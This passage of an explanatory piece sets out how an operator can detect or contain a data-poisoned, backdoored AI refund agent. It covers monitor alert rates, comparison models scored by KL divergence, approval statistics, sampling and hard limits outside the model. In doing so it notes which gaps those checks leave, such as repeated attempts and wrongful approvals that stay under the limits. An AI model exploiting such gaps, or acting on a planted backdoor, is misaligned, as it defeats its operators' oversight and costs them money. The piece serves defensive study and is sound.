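The monitor raises about 1,009 alerts, of which only 9 (0.9%) are real, and it misses one triggered request. If a person needs five minutes per alert, reviewing them all takes about 84 hours, or roughly nine hours per real case.

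Catching more of the triggered requests would barely raise the share of alerts that are real. A monitor that caught all ten would raise 1,010 alerts, 10 of them real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would leave only about 109 alerts, 9 of them real. If the false alarm rate instead rose fifteenfold after a model update, as in Shire and Kim's worst case, the reviewers would face about 15,000 false alerts.

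A second, slower test can reduce the number of alerts a person must read. Suppose it examines only the 1,009 alerts and keeps 90% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones. About 8 real alerts and 10 false ones remain, which a person can read in an afternoon. This assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated. In practice, an unusual but honest request may well look suspicious to both, which would leave more than 10 false alerts.

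The reviewers also have to recognise a real case. After a few hundred harmless alerts, a person may start to dismiss them quickly, and a wrongly approved refund looks much like a legitimate one. Attaching the evidence the decision should have depended on, such as the delivery record and the customer's earlier claims, helps reviewers tell them apart.

One confirmed case is worth far more than the money it saves, because the operator can search the logs for other requests with the same feature and then test whether that feature changes the component's decisions. The investigation can succeed even if the operator doesn't recognise all nine real alerts.

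### Comparison models

An operator without access to internal activity can compare the component's decisions with those of another model. Forethought suggests training a smaller model to imitate the original on data without the trigger, then measuring whether the two differ more when the trigger is present. The suggested measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a component that only approves or refuses, it is

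D = p log(p / q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − q)),

where p is the original's probability of approving the request and q is the smaller model's. If both approve a bad claim with a probability of 3%, D is zero. On a borderline claim with p = 60% and q = 40%, D is only about 0.08. If a trigger raises p to 97% while q stays at 3%, D is about 3.3. A backdoor that reverses a confident refusal should therefore stand out clearly from an ordinary disagreement.

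The shop doesn't know the trigger, so it can't filter it out of the smaller model's training data, but triggers are rare in ordinary traffic. If one request in 100,000 contains the trigger, a random sample of 10,000 requests will contain none about 90% of the time, and a single example among 10,000 would probably have little effect on the smaller model. The shop would have to avoid training it on the original fine-tuning archive, where the poison is more concentrated.

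Two unpoisoned models also disagree, especially when the task calls for judgement. Tong and colleagues' unpoisoned judge and GPT-4o-mini disagreed on more than half of the answers. If a refund model and its comparison model disagreed on 2% of a million claims, a person would have 20,000 claims to read. The shop could limit the review to large values of D, or to cases in which the component approved a claim that the other model would confidently refuse.

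Forethought proposes the method as a research idea and reports no results. It requires an extra model run for each request, though the smaller model can be much cheaper to run than the original. A second model from an unrelated supplier would also work and is less likely to contain the same poison, but it would disagree with the first more often for reasons unrelated to poisoning. For high-value decisions, the shop could pay automatically only when both models approve.

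### Approval rates and sampled decisions

Counting approvals needs no second model and no access to the first one's internal activity. It works best against a change that affects many requests. Suppose the refund shop gets 1,000 claims a day and normally approves 70%. If the claims are independent, the daily number of approvals has a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 14.5.

Ten wrongful approvals a day would not stand out from this variation. An alarm set at three standard deviations would go off only after about 43 extra approvals in one day.

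Smaller groups of claims are more revealing. If one delivery address submits 20 claims and the normal approval rate is 70%, the probability that the component approves all 20 is 0.7^20, or about 0.08%. But among 500 such groups, there is still about a 33% chance that at least one will have all its claims approved by luck. A group can also look suspicious for innocent reasons, such as a faulty batch of kettles that leads to many honest claims about the same product.

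If poisoning made the component too lenient with everyone, its approval rate would have been high from the first day and would not show a sudden rise. The shop should therefore also compare the rate with the one its staff had before the component took over, allowing for any change in the mix of claims.

Reviewing a random sample of decisions is a poor way to find a rare backdoor. In the example with ten triggered requests in a million, a 1% sample means reading 10,000 decisions, and the chance that it includes even one triggered request is

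1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%.

Reviewing the monitor's 1,009 alerts takes about a tenth of the work and should find nine. A small amount of random review is still worth doing, because it is the only one of these methods whose coverage doesn't depend on guessing what poisoning looks like. It also gives the shop an unbiased estimate of how often the component wrongly approves claims, which the shop needs to judge whether an approval rate has become suspicious.

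A sensible reviewer would spend most of their time on large payments and alerts from the monitor, and the rest on a random sample. The reviewer should decide each claim before seeing the component's decision, because knowing that the component approved a claim may incline them to agree.

### Limits enforced outside the model

All of these methods can fail to notice a poisoned acceptance. The operator can still limit what happens next. For one kind of request, the expected loss is

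N × P(accepted) × P(allowed, given accepted) × L,

where N is the number of triggered requests and L is the loss from each one that goes through. Poisoning raises the second factor, perhaps to nearly 1. The operator can lower the third and fourth with an ordinary program that checks each action after the model has chosen it. The program might reject any refund above $100, any command outside a short list, or any connection to an unapproved server. It applies the same rule whether or not the model has a backdoor, because it doesn't use the model's parameters.

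A separate program has to enforce the rule. If the shop only instructs the model never to refund more than $100, the limit depends on the model's compliance, which a backdoor may change. For the same reason, the agent's account should not have permission to edit the rule or turn off the logs.

Forethought proposes that poisoning experiments count such controls as a win for the defenders if they prevent all harm, even when nobody detects the poisoning. In Boisvert and colleagues' strategy memo example, a list of approved destinations would keep the confidential figures from reaching the attacker, and nobody would need to work out why the agent tried to send them.

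It also helps to limit the number of attempts, since a backdoor that rarely works, like the planted trigger in the command-line agents, will probably succeed if the attacker can keep trying. Limiting the refund per request does little against someone who sends 1,000 requests. A limit on total refunds helps, but it needs room for busy days. If the shop normally pays out $50,000 a day and sets the limit at $60,000, an attacker could still take $10,000 a day, or $140,000 in two weeks.

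Delaying approved actions makes imperfect monitoring more valuable. If refunds go out 24 hours after approval, a reviewer who reaches an alert the next morning can still cancel the payment. The delay also makes honest customers wait a day longer for their money.

Irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or publishing private records, should require advance approval from a person who has seen the original request and the exact action. A summary written by the component may leave out whatever is wrong. Requiring two people to approve also protects against a dishonest employee, but takes twice as much staff time.

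Human approval takes staff time even when there is no attack. If 5% of the shop's 1,000 daily claims exceed $100 and each takes six minutes to review, staff spend five hours a day on reviews. Lowering the limit to $50 would reduce the possible loss per claim, but it might send several hundred claims a day to staff, who would soon approve them without reading them. The reviews would then no longer protect the shop, and their cost would cancel most of the savings from using a model.

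Strict permissions have a similar drawback for coding agents. An agent without internet access can't download a library it needs, and one that can't change the live system has to hand its work to a person. Developers may respond by giving the agent more access than it needs, so an operator should periodically check which permissions it uses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to see how well a leading developer can oversee and intervene in the actions of agents on its own systems.

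Limits of this kind protect least when the accepted request is within the rules. A wrongful $60 refund is below the $100 limit. A dangerous answer from a chat model is only text, so the operator needs a separate check on its content. A judge or ranking model can do harm with one inflated score. An employer can reduce the effect by having a person read every application on the shortlist, but that person won't see the better applicants whom the inflated score pushed off it.
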